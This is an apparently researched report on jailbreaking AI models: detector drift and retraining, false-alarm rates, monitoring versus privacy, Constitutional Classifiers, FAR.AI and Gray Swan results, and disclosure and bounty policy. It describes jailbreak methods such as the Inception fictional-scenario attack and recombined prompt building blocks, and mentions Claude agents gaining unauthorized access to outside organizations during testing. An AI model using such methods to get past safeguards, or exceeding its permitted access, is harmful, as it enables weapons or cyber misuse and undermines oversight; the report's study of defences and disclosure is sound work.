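Researchers trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks using the first month of data, then tested it on the following nine months. With the false positive rate held at 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% because the jailbreaks changed and the model was not updated.

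The researchers then retrained the detector every week. In one version, it learned from correct labels for all the previous weeks' requests, which would require people to read every request. In the other, the detector labelled each week's requests itself, and the researchers added those labels to its training data as if they were correct. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed over the whole test period.

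| Detector | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The detector could improve by learning from its own labels because the jailbreaks changed slowly. A new variant usually resembled those from the previous week closely enough for the detector to label it correctly, and training on that variant prepared the detector for the next one.

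Self-training needed enough correctly labelled data at the start. When the researchers used only one week of it, self-training missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, even with a looser false positive limit of 0.3%. When they also retrained only every two months, it missed 4.5%, the same as a detector that they never retrained. To save money, they also tried retraining on only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, but this made it slightly worse than no retraining.

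Self-training would also fail if an entirely new kind of jailbreak appeared, because the detector would label it harmless and then learn from the mistake. For this reason, the researchers built a second system, called active monitoring, which examines what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. It works in three steps:

1. It selects requests that drew a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the reusable text from the user's question.
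3. The system combines that text with ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, it flags the text as a jailbreak.

The variety matters because a model given a long role play sometimes answers the original question again instead of the new one. All ten answers would then be harmful in the same way, and the system would correctly classify the prompt as not universal.

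At a 1% false positive rate, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers, fewer than the retrained detector. But it did better than the retrained detector on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that weren't in the data. Among those that drew harmful answers, it caught 79% of one kind and 51% of the other, while the retrained detector caught 14% and 10%.

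Detectors in 2026 probably perform worse than these results suggest. The jailbreaks were written by humans, fit into a single message and came from people assumed not to know about the detector. They also date from a year when famous prompts circulated for months. By late 2024, members of the cybercrime forums that Hughes and colleagues studied were complaining that methods lasted only days or a week. At that pace, a weekly update could arrive after many users had switched to other methods.

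### Most alerts can be false

Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if jailbreaks are rare. Here is an invented example. Among 1,000,000 requests, 100 are jailbreaks. A detector catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other requests:

- It finds 99 of the 100 jailbreaks.
- It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests.
- Only 99 of its roughly 1,099 alerts, or about 9%, are real.

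In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are jailbreaks, *d* the share of jailbreaks the detector catches and *f* its false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, about one request in six was a jailbreak. At the same 0.1% false positive rate, more than 99% of the retrained detector's alerts would have been for actual jailbreaks. A developer that judged a detector by a test set like this could greatly overestimate the share of its alerts that would be correct on ordinary traffic.

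If the developer in the invented example automatically banned every account with an alert, it could ban about ten innocent users for every guilty one. Frequent users would be most at risk. If errors were independent, someone who sent 1,000 harmless requests would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999^1000). In practice, false alarms probably cluster among users such as security workers and crime novelists, whose ordinary requests look suspicious.

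A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it were just as accurate and entirely independent, it would keep 98 of the 99 real alerts and about one of the 1,000 false ones. But different classifiers often make mistakes on the same requests. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alerts, the developer would have 98 real alerts and 200 false ones, still far too many errors for automatic bans.

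Milder responses make more sense for uncertain alerts, because having one answer blocked harms an innocent user much less than losing an account. At OpenAI, an account that crosses a risk threshold may get a closer automated review and, in some cases, a human one. The company can then add monitoring, make the model more cautious for that user or restrict some of its abilities before it considers a ban. It calls enforcement against whole accounts "a coarse tool" and lets users appeal.

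The rarity of jailbreaks also limits the value of active monitoring. When the researchers used it to relabel everything their retrained detector had passed as harmless, the share of jailbreaks caught rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, while false positives rose from 1% to 1.1%. In the invented example, that would add about 1,000 false alarms and catch an average of 0.1 more jailbreaks. Active monitoring therefore seems more useful for showing analysts new kinds of attack than for making automatic decisions.

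An account also doesn't always represent one person. A company may send thousands of customers' questions through a single account, so a ban would cut off all of them for one customer's jailbreak. OpenAI lets such companies attach an identifier for each end user, so it can act against that person alone. An account may also be used by someone who stole its credentials. In one case Anthropic investigated, an attacker used a victim's API key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

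### Conversations that developers can't watch

Monitoring works better when a developer keeps more data, but users have good reasons not to want their conversations kept. People discuss their health, legal problems and work with chatbots, and most of them have done nothing wrong. OpenAI limits its reviewers' access to user information and requires them to work in secure systems. Tools like Clio reduce how much staff have to read, but the developer still has to process the conversations.

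Business customers such as banks, hospitals and law firms often have strict rules about who may see their data, and many want zero data retention, which means the AI company doesn't keep their prompts or the answers. A live classifier can still check each request, but the developer can't search old conversations for a jailbreak it learned about later, or connect requests that looked harmless on their own.

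Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 was meant to prevent this, but many customers objected. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company dropped the requirement in September, after OpenAI had adopted zero retention. A strict rule is hard to maintain when customers who dislike it can go to another developer.

The replacement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, is a compromise in which businesses can keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials, but they send alerts to the customer, whose staff can review them without involving anyone at Anthropic. Eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and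 5.1 until the system is ready for them.

This arrangement still allows requests to be compared over time, but Anthropic may learn less about new jailbreaks. For example, a bank that catches an employee using one might discipline the employee without telling Anthropic how the jailbreak worked.

When someone runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no logs of its use. The developer can still learn about a guide from forums or testers, but can't find out how many people have used it.

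## How well can developers block a known guide?

A developer that has a copy of a guide can easily block its exact text, but blocking the method it describes is much harder. Some developers have become good at this, while well-known jailbreaks still work on other developers' systems.

### Four responses, from fastest to slowest

The fastest response is a text filter that rejects any request containing the wording that readers of the guide all paste. The developer doesn't have to train a model, but the filter stops working when someone rewords the prompt.

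Retraining a safety classifier takes longer. The developer needs examples of the jailbreak, harmless requests that look similar, and a test of how many ordinary requests the new version would block. In June 2026 Anthropic had a strong reason to hurry because its newest model was offline, and it had a new classifier for the technique in Amazon's report ready within 18 days of the government's order.

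Retraining the model is usually slower still, because the change can affect everything else the model does and the developer has to test for that. A retrained model can then refuse even where no classifier is running, but it may learn to recognize only the specific attacks it was trained on. Ye and colleagues, whose fake-reasoning experiments appear earlier, concluded that models resist known attacks largely by memorizing their patterns.

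Suspending one account can take seconds, but the developer has to identify each of a guide's readers separately, so suspending accounts is probably the slowest response to a popular guide. It is most useful against persistent users, because someone who keeps adjusting a blocked prompt until it works leaves a trail of blocked requests. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) suggests investigating users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, partly because they may have found a weakness that needs fixing.

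### One wording and the method behind it

To build the jailbreaks for its leaderboard of AI models, FAR.AI took ideas from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and wrote new text for each. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Leaderboard* that developers patch widely shared wordings, so they expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well.

This gave them 67 building blocks, including a few of their own, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A developer that blocked a million of the resulting texts would miss more than 99% of them.

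A fix can also cover only one subject. An experienced tester at FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. But for chemical weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks, the tester found about as many on the newer model as on the old one, or more. The developer seems to have protected one subject without blocking the methods, which still worked on the others.

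### Rapid response

Researchers had mostly tried to build models that would resist every attack, but outsiders broke some of these defences within hours of release. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) assumed that some jailbreaks would always get through, and measured how well a developer could recover after seeing just one example of an attack.

Researchers used six kinds of jailbreak against GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each with a filter that checked incoming requests. For each kind, a language model read one successful example, summarized the trick, and wrote 1,000 new prompts applying it to other harmful requests. The researchers then trained the filter on these prompts and on harmless requests from real chatbot logs.

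The retrained filter cut the success rate of the same kinds of jailbreak by 99.6%. It cut the success rate of altered versions it had not been trained on, such as requests in a different cipher, by 93.6%.

The variants made the filter much more effective. When the researchers trained it on the original examples alone, repeated many times, about 12% of the jailbreaks in the two tests still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used 1,000 variants of each example.

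Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules, a more flexible kind of text filter. Rules written from one example of each jailbreak cut the success rate of those kinds of jailbreak more than 15-fold. They lost much more of their effect on altered versions than the retrained filter did, which is direct evidence that matching a jailbreak's wording is a weaker defence than learning its method.

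However, the researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so nobody was trying to beat the new filter. They also assumed the developer could recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before, but the researchers trained and tested it on harmless requests from the same source, so it might have wrongly blocked more requests from other users.

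A single fake nude can do serious damage, and Peng and colleagues warn that a fast fix is not enough when one answer can do that much harm.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks that nobody has reported yet. Their training begins with a "constitution", a written list of the content that is allowed and the content that isn't. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the process:

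1. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers, both harmful and harmless, that cover the whole list.
2. Automated tools translate and reword them, and recast some in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. A language model reads descriptions of known techniques and writes further attacks.
4. The developer trains one classifier on the requests and another on the answers, and adds ordinary harmless requests to reduce false positives.

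Developers can use a newly discovered guide in the second or third step, where its method becomes a pattern for many new training examples. The answer classifier may work without the guide, because it checks each answer as the model writes it and stops the answer if the content looks harmful, whatever trick produced it.

Anthropic tested two versions of the system. In the test of the prototype, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten weapons questions. Nobody succeeded, despite a prize of up to $15,000. Anthropic traced one apparent success to a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the classifier had flagged it. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

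The improved version of the classifiers produced Anthropic's best-known figures. It cut the share of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts that succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. It also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in the sample of 5,000, which is small enough to be chance.

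In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the system for a week, and 339 people took part. It withstood them for five days. By the end, four people had got answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons, and one of them had used a clearly universal jailbreak.

Real attackers would have had a harder time than the participants for two reasons. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, but it could have updated them on a commercial service. The participants also had an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone planning an attack would have to find out by following the instructions.

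### The second generation

Further testing revealed jailbreaks that made the request and the answer each look harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This worked better but used 50% more computing power.

To reduce the compute needed, they added a probe of the model's internal activity, which takes very little compute to run. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier. The table compares this system with the earlier ones. A high-risk vulnerability is a jailbreak that got detailed answers to more than five of eight weapons questions.

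| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-teaming attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

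The final system is much cheaper, and Anthropic estimates that it would add only about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The gain in security is less certain because the testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the previous generation's rate, they would find about 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system is probably stronger, but a single discovery is weak evidence for ranking it above the others.

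Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, measured from the original 0.38%. The drop is about a third when measured from the previous-generation system's rate of 0.073%, also shown in the table.

### The safety margin

A classifier in effect gives each request a score for how harmful it looks, and the developer chooses the score at which to start blocking. A lower cut-off creates a wider safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 harmful requests and 100,000 harmless ones from 0 to 100, with these invented results:

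| Block requests that score at least | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 500 |
| 50 | 20 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 4 | 15,000 |

Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 50 stops 80 more harmful requests and blocks 2,500 more harmless ones. Lowering it again to 20 stops only 16 more harmful requests and blocks another 12,000 harmless ones. The developer has to decide whether those 16 are dangerous enough to justify annoying so many people.

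For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much wider than for any earlier model. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers aim to block completely.
- High-risk dual use, such as breaking into a system to test its security. The classifiers aim to block this too, until Anthropic has a better way to recognize legitimate professionals.
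- Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find. The classifiers block a large fraction of this as part of the margin.
- Benign use, such as debugging, which they should allow but sometimes block by mistake.

A wide margin also weakens jailbreaks. A prompt that makes a request look somewhat more innocent than it is may get a response to a request within the margin, but a request for ransomware still scores high enough to be refused. Anthropic believes this happened with the technique in Amazon's report, which led to the political dispute over Fable 5.

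Anthropic afterwards trained a classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but published no equivalent figure for other jailbreaks. Anthropic says that in a few of the remaining cases, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also produces more false positives, including on debugging requests, although Anthropic lists debugging as a benign use.

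Blocking this much was unpopular. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* used the question "What is protein?" to show how strict the filters were at launch. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

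Anthropic has since reduced these false positives. In August it adjusted Fable 5's biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. Fable 5.1, the model's successor, still has a wide margin for cybersecurity. Its classifiers are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5, but they produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch.

### FAR.AI's comparison of developers

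For FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard, Timm and colleagues made 1,000 jailbreaks by combining their building blocks at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations. The test had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

Running every jailbreak on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers used three rounds. A jailbreak first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a subject, then on at least half of 24 others. In the last round, the researchers tried it on all 72 and counted it as universal for that subject if it worked on at least 75%.

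| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among the tester's 500 | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The tester had not tailored the combinations to any particular model, yet 77% of them were universal on Grok 4.5 in at least one subject. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports an average cost of $24 for cyberattacks alone on that model.

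These costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. When the researchers checked their automated scoring against human judgements of 600 responses, it had missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks but wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes.

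Scoring errors are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Timm and colleagues attribute the stronger results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced in mid-2025. They point out that the other developers could use defences that are already public. If they are right, many guides still work because some developers haven't adopted known defences.

The leaderboard did not test whether the answers were accurate. It also scored only resistance to jailbreaks, so a model that refused every question would have got a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that addresses the second problem by rewarding models for refusing harmful requests, including under common jailbreak techniques, and for answering harmless ones.

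### The newest models

The security company Gray Swan tests new models as they come out. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards against weapons requests. These are its results for three models it reported on in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
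| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Gray Swan counts individual successes, while FAR.AI counted only jailbreaks that worked on most requests in a subject. These rates therefore don't show that the new models are weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, for which FAR.AI found no jailbreaks.

A persistent attacker may still succeed even if each attempt is unlikely to work. Fifty independent attempts would give a 51% chance of at least one success if each had a 1.4% chance of working, and a 95% chance if each had a 5.7% chance. But the developer might notice the failures and restrict the account before the attacker reached 50 attempts.

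In Gray Swan's latest public contest, held from November 16 to 27, 4,508 people made 5.7 million jailbreak attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% on GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, succeeded against any model. Most people who try to jailbreak a model on their own apparently fail, which helps explain why they would want a guide.

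### Attacks that testers haven't found

A search that finds no jailbreaks can still miss many. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the calculation used earlier for repeated failures, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still be universal jailbreaks. With more than 100 million possible combinations, that would be roughly 300,000.

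FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, in which software repeatedly changes a prompt according to how the model responds. These cost more to run but can work on models that resist every fixed prompt. The results for Anthropic's third system in the earlier table depended on who tested it. Participants in the company's bounty programme found no universal jailbreak, but outside experts with automated tools found one after considerable effort.

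In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5, Davies reported that his team had found jailbreaks for every frontier model it tested, although finding them had become much harder. Later models may be an exception, but Anthropic thinks complete resistance is probably impossible, and Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak in July 2026.

### Models that nobody can recall

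DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, has had trouble with public jailbreaks for some time. Fortune (2025) reported that its R1 model failed all 50 tests in which researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used common jailbreak prompts.

More than a year later, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI in *Security Stress Test*. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort to use. Two other attacks each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

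Struppek and colleagues ran these tests through DeepSeek's official service, where the company can still add a text filter or a classifier. It can't add either to copies people have already downloaded. A business that runs its own copy can install a filter, but an attacker who runs one has no reason to.

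## Should guides be published, reported privately or taken down?

Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish it, report it privately to the developer or keep it secret. If they publish it, the website hosting the guide can leave it up or remove it. Security researchers have faced these choices with software flaws for decades, and many follow a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the software's developer, waits a few months while the developer prepares a fix, and then publishes.

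### What publication achieves

Publishing a jailbreak lets other people check whether it works. The paper that introduced the Scots Gaelic method described earlier explained how to use it, so Souly and colleagues could show that it gave no usable bomb-making instructions. Likewise, because Pliny the Liberator had posted examples, Anthropic could dispute Pliny's June 2026 claim about Claude Fable 5, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek.

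Publicity can also push a developer to act. Davies, whose team had jailbroken every model it tested, attributes recent progress on safeguards to effort and investment, and had seen no evidence that smarter models were the main cause. If that is right, bad publicity can improve safeguards by giving companies a reason to spend money on them.

Publishing a result can also warn the public. *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in October 2026, less than two weeks before the US midterm elections, described how the news site Transformer had jailbroken Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, in a long conversation. The model wrote an 11-page plan for discouraging Americans from voting. The plan proposed 135 convincing fake TikTok personas and another 3,000 accounts to flood comment sections, with Detroit, Atlanta and Las Vegas as targets. The article showed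 voters and officials what such an operation might look like, though it isn't evidence that anyone ran one.

### Who else reads it

The main objection to publishing a guide is that it lets people use a method they couldn't have found themselves. In Gray Swan's November contest, about three-quarters of the participants failed to jailbreak any model, and people like them would gain the most from a guide.

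Some readers of these guides may be dangerous. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons, design explosives and plan attacks. The reports suggest that violent groups teach these methods to members who wouldn't have discovered them alone, but they don't establish that a jailbroken model made any attack possible.

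Publishing a jailbreak can get it fixed sooner, but it also lets more people use it. To use invented numbers, suppose 10 people who mean harm would discover a jailbreak themselves, 1,000 would use it if it were posted, and the publicity would lead the developer to fix it in 3 days. Publication then gives harmful users 1,000 × 3 = 3,000 person-days of access. A private report that leads to a fix after *t* days gives them 10 × *t*, so it does less damage if the fix takes less than 300 days.

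If the developer ignores the report, *t* keeps growing, so the case for publication depends a lot on how developers treat private reports.

The finder can also publish a result without the full method. According to CNAS (2026), the Washington think tank where Hayum works, Britain's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The public can learn something about the model's safeguards from that fact alone, and it gives an attacker almost nothing to use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* likewise compares what it costs to jailbreak particular developers' models, which puts pressure on those developers.

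Checking a claim requires the method, but only a few trusted people need to have it. Posting the full prompt usually adds little useful information to the warning while greatly increasing the danger.

### Why "fix it, then publish" works less well for jailbreaks

A software patch usually closes a particular flaw, and attackers gain little from reading about the flaw once everyone has installed the patch. AI companies have one advantage here, because they can update a hosted model for all its users at once.

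However, fixes for jailbreaks tend to be partial. After one fix, Grok 4.5 resisted FAR.AI's jailbreak methods on requests about biological weapons but not on requests about chemical ones. Publishing a method after a partial fix gives readers a starting point for the next variant.

An old method may also work on a new model. 0DIN reported that eleven jailbreaks already in its catalogue worked on Fable 5 within hours of the launch. 0DIN sells security services, so it has an interest in a high count, and the count doesn't measure how harmful the answers were. But Futurism describes a separate study in which a jailbreak discovered more than seven months earlier still worked on many leading models.

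The biggest difference is that many models can share a weakness. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. Its public notice *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes a jailbreak called Inception, which uses a fictional scenario. Nearly the same wording worked on models from eight developers.

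A finder who wants to publish Inception safely would have to wait for all eight developers to fix it. If each had a 90% chance of doing so within the agreed period, independently of the others, the chance that all eight would meet the deadline would be 0.9^8, or about 43%. If any developer missed it, the finder would have to either keep waiting or expose that developer's users. For open-weight models the wait would never end, because developers can't update the copies that people have already downloaded.

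So a fix by one developer doesn't justify publishing a full prompt that helps with weapons. A finder should also consider what the models that are still vulnerable could do. If the most capable of them can only write rude jokes or give instructions already found in any library, publication does little harm.

### The bounty programmes

OpenAI and Anthropic both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also has a newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared their terms in August 2026:

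| | Weapons bounties (OpenAI and Anthropic) | Anthropic's cybersecurity programme |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Applicants whom the company accepts | Anyone |
| Secrecy agreement | Required | None |
| Payment | Yes, if the report qualifies | None |
| Publishing the findings | Only with the company's consent | Allowed once the finder has agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Telling other affected developers | Unclear | Allowed |

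Participants in Anthropic's weapons bounty may not disclose even a resolved jailbreak without the company's express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

Companies have a good reason to demand some secrecy, since a participant who published a weapons jailbreak too early could help someone build a weapon. Fixes are often partial, so there is also a case for keeping the full prompts secret afterwards. It is much harder to justify permanent silence about whether a jailbreak existed and how long the company took to fix it, because that information would embarrass the company but wouldn't help an attacker much.

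The uncertainty about telling other developers may be more dangerous. Someone who submitted a jailbreak like Inception to one company could be unsure whether the agreement allowed them to warn the other seven. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can pass jailbreaks on to each other, but the first company has to choose to do so, and developers outside the Forum aren't included.

Secrecy also puts some testers off. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement just to tell an organization what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay them. Users of the discussion site Hacker News made similar complaints about OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5. One wrote that the work suited their interests but the agreement was a lot to ask. It is unclear from these comments how many capable testers stayed away.

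Anthropic opened the cybersecurity programme after the US government restricted Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains its better terms, since biological and chemical weapons are no less serious. The timing supports them, but a leaked weapons jailbreak could do more irreversible damage than most cybersecurity jailbreaks, which would justify stricter terms for weapons jailbreaks even without outside pressure.

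### Developers with no clear route

Most other developers offer less. Where Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) have programmes for reporting security flaws, those programmes exclude jailbreaks. They cover problems like stolen company data or access to someone else's account.

Google directs people to the feedback tools in its products, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. The other option is a form for reporting illegal content, but Google doesn't promise to act on reports. Both tools are designed for reporting a single bad answer and have no place to explain a method that can produce many.

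Google says it has no disclosure programme because fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Rapid response experiments by Peng and colleagues support this, at least for filters and against attackers who don't adapt. Even if a full fix takes as long as Google says, a report would help it block the method temporarily and monitor its use.

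SpaceXAI asks people to email reports about its models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company a universal jailbreak with screenshots of several harmful answers, including partly hidden evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI may have read the report and acted on it without replying further, but Barton-Cooper had no way to know.

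Legal risk may discourage companies from replying to reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer's records of its models' risks could later help people who sue it for negligence. This motive is plausible but unproven, and understaffing would also explain the lack of replies. Ignoring a report is legally risky too, because the sender still has a record of it.

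Finders sometimes publish when they feel ignored. In May 2026, a researcher called AIM-Nelson posted a claimed universal jailbreak for Claude. They said they did so after 94 days without a response from Anthropic, and that the bounty platform HackerOne had dismissed two of their reports. This is only AIM-Nelson's account, and HackerOne may have had good reasons for the dismissals. But if the jailbreak was real, publishing it gave attackers a working method before there was a fix.

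### A shared office for jailbreak reports

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately:

- Secrecy agreements should cover full prompts and harmful answers, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They should also allow researchers to tell governments and other affected developers.
- Developers should publish their criteria for a severe jailbreak in enough detail for an expert to apply them, and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.
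- Reporting programmes should run all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two for one product.
- Developers should regularly exchange jailbreaks and fixes, and disclose how much they use the existing channel for this.

They propose an independent clearinghouse for the longer term. It would verify the identity of people who submit jailbreaks, grade every report by the same standard and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once. Developers would have a limited time to prepare fixes. The clearinghouse would then help the finder publish safely, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and release figures on how long each company took.

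The clearinghouse would largely solve the problem of warning eight companies about one weakness, but it would also hold a collection of the most dangerous jailbreaks, which criminals and intelligence agencies would want to steal. It couldn't force a company to fix anything, although publishing repair times would make delays embarrassing.

Researchers at MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities have built a first piece of such a system. Their tool FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers choose to respond.

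### The December complaint

A neutral body can publicize a jailbreak without getting it permanently fixed, as happened with Inception. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of December 5, describes a researcher's complaint that Anthropic had not answered reports about this jailbreak. The researcher appears to be Dave Kuszmar. AInauten News' *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) summarizes his July article on jailbreaking nearly all the major models.

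A researcher and colleagues at the CERT group found seven ways to jailbreak language models. The jailbroken models' answers included recipes for petrol bombs, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on setting up a uranium enrichment plant. Two of the methods worked on Claude. The researcher reported them to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's share sale, the researcher retried one of the two, called Inception, and the same prompts still worked on Claude.

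If so, Anthropic failed at the easiest part of the job, because even a simple text filter can block an unchanged prompt. The word "resolved" may still have been accurate when the company used it, because the weakness could have returned in any of the several models Anthropic has released since the CERT notice in April 2025. Developers can guard against this by testing every reported jailbreak on each new model before release.

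The complaint is evidence that an old jailbreak worked again, but it doesn't show that anyone used it to do harm. Recipes for petrol bombs are easy to find, and a list of steps for enriching uranium is a very small part of what a weapons programme needs.

The researcher also links the unanswered reports to incidents in which Claude agents entered outside systems. These seem to be the incidents Common Dreams covered in July, when Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its cybersecurity evaluations and found that three models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations. The link is weak because the incidents happened during Anthropic's internal testing. They are mainly evidence of how well the company contained its own models, and don't show that a jailbreak caused them.

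### Pliny's withheld jailbreak

In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it. If the jailbreak works as claimed, keeping it from people who would misuse it is a strong reason to withhold it. But nobody else can test the claim, whereas in June Pliny had posted examples for Anthropic to examine.

If the finder neither publishes the method nor reports it to the developer, the developer can't fix the weakness directly. Meanwhile, someone else may discover the same jailbreak and be less careful with it.

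A finder in this position could give the prompt to a tester whom both sides trust, such as a government institute. The tester could confirm that the jailbreak works and say so publicly without releasing it. An easier option is to post a digital fingerprint of the text, which would later prove that the finder had the prompt on that date, but not that the prompt worked.

### Taking guides down

In December 2025 Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, a forum with more than 229,000 members. PiunikaWeb reported that the notice cited Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. Members complained that they had received no warning. Some speculated that Reddit was protecting its data-sharing deals with companies like OpenAI, because jailbreak prompts might end up in the data.

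Around the same time, X announced new terms of service that took effect on January 15, 2026. They forbid jailbreaking, as well as prompt engineering and prompt injection intended to override safety controls, and users who break the terms can lose their accounts. PiunikaWeb also mentions GitHub removing repositories, and suggests that the platforms were acting together. The similar timing is weak evidence of coordination, since the platforms all faced the same bad publicity about AI misuse.

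Removing guides makes the most sense as a way to stop casual readers. The Reddit forum about jailbreaking Claude had far more visitors than contributions, so most of them came to read. Someone who finds a guide through a search engine may not bother to join a private chat server to get the next one. Committed authors will move elsewhere, but they need guides least.

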